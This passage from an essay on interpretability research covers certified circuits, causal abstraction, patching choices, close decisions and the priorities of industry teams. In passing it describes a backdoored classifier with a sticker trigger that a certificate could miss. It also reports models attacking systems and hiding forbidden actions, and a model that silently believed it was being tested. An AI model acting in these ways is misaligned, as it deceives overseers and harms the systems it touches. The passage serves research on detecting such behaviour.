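A method may also find an explanation where there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a study in which standard brain-scan analysis appeared to find social emotions in a dead salmon. The paper reports that several interpretability methods, including SAEs, produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, and it recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. The same test would be useful for certificates, because a verifier can also certify a circuit in an untrained network. A small error is stronger evidence for an explanation if random circuits of the same size have much larger errors.

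### Agreement under interventions

One reply is to require the explanation and the network to agree both when they run normally and when someone changes their internal values. The theory of causal abstraction makes this precise. In the version used by Atticus Geiger and co-authors, as summarised by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, a researcher divides the network's neurons into groups and matches each group with a variable in the explanation. Changing a group of neurons must then have the same effect as changing the matching variable.

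Consider a network that adds three numbers between 0 and 1. Its hidden unit and output are

$$h = a + b + wc, \qquad y = h + (1 - w)c$$

for some fixed weight $w$. The proposed explanation is that the hidden unit computes $S = a + b$ and the output then adds $c$. Since $y$ always equals $a + b + c$, the explanation predicts every output exactly, whatever $w$ is.

If we run the network on an input with $c = 1$, record $h$, and insert it into a run with $c = 0$, the output is $a + b + w$, where $a$ and $b$ come from the first input. Doing the same with $S$ in the explanation gives $a + b$. The explanation is nearly right if $w$ is 0.02, but if $w$ is 0.5 it is wrong by 0.5, and comparing ordinary outputs could not have revealed this error.

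Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, extended the theory from exact matches to approximate ones. Let $L_i(u)$ be the state of the network on input $u$ after an intervention $i$, and let $\tau$ translate that state into the variables of the explanation. Let $H_{\omega(i)}(u)$ be the state of the explanation after the matching intervention $\omega(i)$. In its worst-case form, and with the same input for both models, the error is the largest distance between the two:

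$$\alpha = \max_{u,\,i} \; d\bigl(\tau(L_i(u)),\; H_{\omega(i)}(u)\bigr)$$

In the example, $\alpha = w$. If the only intervention allowed is to do nothing, and $d$ compares only outputs, then $\alpha$ is the $\delta$ of an ordinary certificate. A certificate for $\alpha$ would therefore be a stronger result of the same kind. According to the survey *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024), the extended theory also covers probabilistic models.

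In practice, researchers usually measure an average instead. Interchange intervention accuracy, a score from Geiger and co-authors, is the share of transfers like the one above after which the network and the explanation give the same answer. A perfect score doesn't guarantee that the explanation is unique. In the exclusive-or network, Méloux and colleagues tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to the neurons with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm. Across their larger set of networks, fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect match.

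They suggest that the score is partly at fault because it ignores neurons outside the match. Full causal abstraction requires an account of every low-level state. Another strict test is completeness, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe as a common criterion for circuits. A researcher removes the same components from the circuit and from the full network, and the two outputs must stay close for every choice of components. A circuit with 20 components has about a million such choices.

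Completeness doesn't identify a single correct circuit for the two-bit network either. Removing a component has the same effect on any exact circuit that contains it as on the full network, because exclusive or cancels the component's contribution. All 16 exact circuits are therefore complete. This may be the correct result. All the components are active in the network, and their contributions cancel in more than one way, so there may be no fact about which circuit is the real one.

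### The method of patching

Measured faithfulness also depends on how a researcher patches the discarded components. The choices that Miller and colleagues list include the replacement value and the direction of the test. A researcher can damage an ordinary run by patching in other activations, or start from a damaged run and restore some of the original ones.

These tests can give opposite results. Suppose a network outputs the larger of two activations, $h_1$ and $h_2$, which are both 1 on an ordinary prompt and both 0 on a contrasting one. Setting $h_1$ to 0 on the ordinary prompt leaves the output at 1, so $h_1$ seems irrelevant. Setting $h_1$ to 1 on the contrasting prompt raises the output from 0 to 1, so $h_1$ seems to account for the whole difference between the two outputs.

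Hadad and colleagues certify over a range of patch values, which makes the result less dependent on one arbitrary choice. In this example, the circuit that keeps only $h_1$ passes the check on the ordinary prompt, because the output is 1 for any $h_2$ between 0 and 1. It fails on the contrasting prompt, where the output changes with $h_2$. Certifying over the range therefore reveals redundancy that a single patch would have hidden.

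However, the researcher chooses the range, and that choice can change the circuit a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues' circuit for one sentence became 25 times as large when an adversary chose the ablations. The measure of error also matters. Hadad and colleagues' digit circuits nearly doubled in size when the limit applied to all ten logits instead of one. A certificate can justify a statement such as "these components suffice for this logit under these patches", which is narrower than "these components produce the behaviour".

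### Inputs outside the domain

A certificate does not apply outside its input domain, where some of the behaviour people most want to rule out may occur. Suppose someone has trained an image classifier to misread any picture containing a particular small sticker. The neurons that detect the sticker are inactive on ordinary pictures. If the domain includes only ordinary pictures, a search for a certified circuit could discard those neurons, and the certificate would still hold with an error of zero.

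Small neighbourhoods around test images are unlikely to include the trigger. An image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels. If each pixel value runs from 0 to 1 and can change by up to 0.01, one neighbourhood fills at most $0.02^{784}$ of the space of possible images, or about $10^{-1332}$. Neighbourhoods around 60,000 digits would together fill at most $10^{-1327}$. The rest of the space is mostly meaningless noise, but it also includes every clearly different digit and every picture with a sticker.

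A global bound would solve the problem, but for trained networks such bounds exist only in toy cases. Gross and colleagues could cover every input of their network because there are only 16.8 million, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ texts of ten tokens. A developer could instead check each new input and rely on the explanation only when the input falls inside the certified domain, but with neighbourhoods as small as the ones above, hardly any new input would.

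### Close decisions

A small change in the output can still reverse a decision. Suppose a model's two highest logits are 2.00 and 1.95, and a certificate limits the error in each logit to 0.03. In the simplified model, these logits could be 1.97 and 1.98, so it would choose the other answer.

In general, let $a$ be the top logit, $b$ any other logit, and $\delta$ the tolerance for each. The gap in the simplified model is at least

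$$(a - \delta) - (b + \delta) = (a - b) - 2\delta$$

An original gap of more than $2\delta$ therefore guarantees the same choice. In the example, the gap is 0.05 and twice the tolerance is 0.06, so the choice is not guaranteed. A tolerance of 0.02 would have been enough. Hadad and colleagues' certificates for all ten digit logits have a tolerance of 4, so they guarantee the same digit only where the network's highest logit exceeds the second highest by more than 8.

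The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because errors in two logits are often correlated. If both logits rise by 0.03, their order can't change. A verifier can therefore bound the error in the gap directly. If the gap changes by at most $\delta'$, an original gap larger than $\delta'$ guarantees that the order stays the same.

A reversal matters less when the model samples its answers at random. If only those two answers are possible, the first has a probability of 51.2% in the original model and at least 49.8% in the simplified one. But when a language model always picks the top token, one reversal changes the text that every later token depends on, so the rest of the output may differ. If each token independently had a 0.1% chance of a reversal, a text of 1,000 tokens would have no reversals only 37% of the time.

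Teuber and colleagues' solution is to require agreement only where the original network is confident. This suits many uses, but it leaves out close decisions, which may be the ones someone wants explained.

### Certified but hard to understand

A circuit can pass every test above and still be hard to understand, either because it is too large or because its few parts each mix many things, as balanced states do. Passing these tests is therefore not enough to make an explanation good.

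Gross and colleagues grade an explanation by how short a proof it makes possible and how tight the resulting bound is. A tight bound from a short proof is good evidence of understanding, because the proof must have used some regularity in the network.

This grading can help researchers choose between rival explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that two teams had published incompatible accounts of networks that learn group operations, such as combining rearrangements. Wu and colleagues' proofs were only weak evidence against one of those accounts, because a better proof might have supported it.

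Ayonrinde and Jaburi think highly of compact proofs but argue that a good explanation needs further virtues. They draw these from the philosophy of science and give most of them a mathematical definition. One is that an explanation should be hard to vary, meaning that no small edit improves

$$\log P(\text{data} \mid E) - k(E)$$

where $E$ is the explanation and $k(E)$ is its complexity. A circuit with a removable component fails this test, because removing the component lowers $k$ without making the predictions worse. They suspect that SAE explanations often fail it too, since some features help to reconstruct an activation but barely affect the model's output. Such features are in effect free parameters.

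Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of an explanation's simplicity: the number of entities in it, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. A balanced state that combines 100 neurons with unrelated weights counts as one entity, but describing it takes 100 numbers. A certificate for a model with only a few such states would look simple by the first measure and complicated by the second.

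Ayonrinde and Jaburi find compact proofs weakest on unification, the ability of one explanation to cover many phenomena. Circuits have the same weakness. For example, language models use induction heads, which continue patterns that appeared earlier in the text, for many tasks. Separate certificates for ten tasks could all involve the same heads, but an explanation that connects the tasks would get no credit for doing so. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a catalogue of a model's features to naming every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the beetles evolved or interact.

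These virtues are reasons to prefer one explanation over another, but an explanation could have many of them and still be false. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also score the methods by their own judgement, using a rubric. A certificate covers less than these virtues do, but anyone can check it.

### Are complete explanations worth pursuing?

Two leading industrial teams have moved away from complete explanations. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering as its main aim. The team now chooses problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe, and measures its progress by experiment.

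Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team used to concentrate on breaking models into interpretable components and describing how these interact, but it now favours work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people may learn less from reading it. Another is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. Lindsey adds that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while tools that translate internal activity into text have been more tractable. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

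One such tool is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One language model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model apparently believed it was being tested but did not say so.

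Here too, a small error does not show that the explanation is right. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly reward truthful descriptions. The two models could in principle come to use phrases that mean one thing to the second model and another to a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with independent methods.

Other researchers have become more hopeful about detailed explanations. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, of the company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread its early evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts. When Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate cases, about 90% of the cases in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis and notes that the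 percentages depend on the chosen thresholds.

The essay drew enthusiasm and criticism. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. That estimate is compatible with Cammarata's percentages, because a short description of each neuron's main function can leave out nearly everything about how the neurons work together.

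Later experiments support part of Cammarata's case. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. If this holds widely, certified circuits made of neurons may be easier to interpret than researchers feared.

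Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also tested how much of a model they could discard. In a 35-billion-parameter model, they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers, which contain most of its neurons, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. That increase is an average over text. Which activations are removed also changes each time the model runs, so the remaining ones do not form a fixed circuit. A certificate would have to bound the combined effect of all the weak activations on every input, including any on which they add up instead of cancelling.
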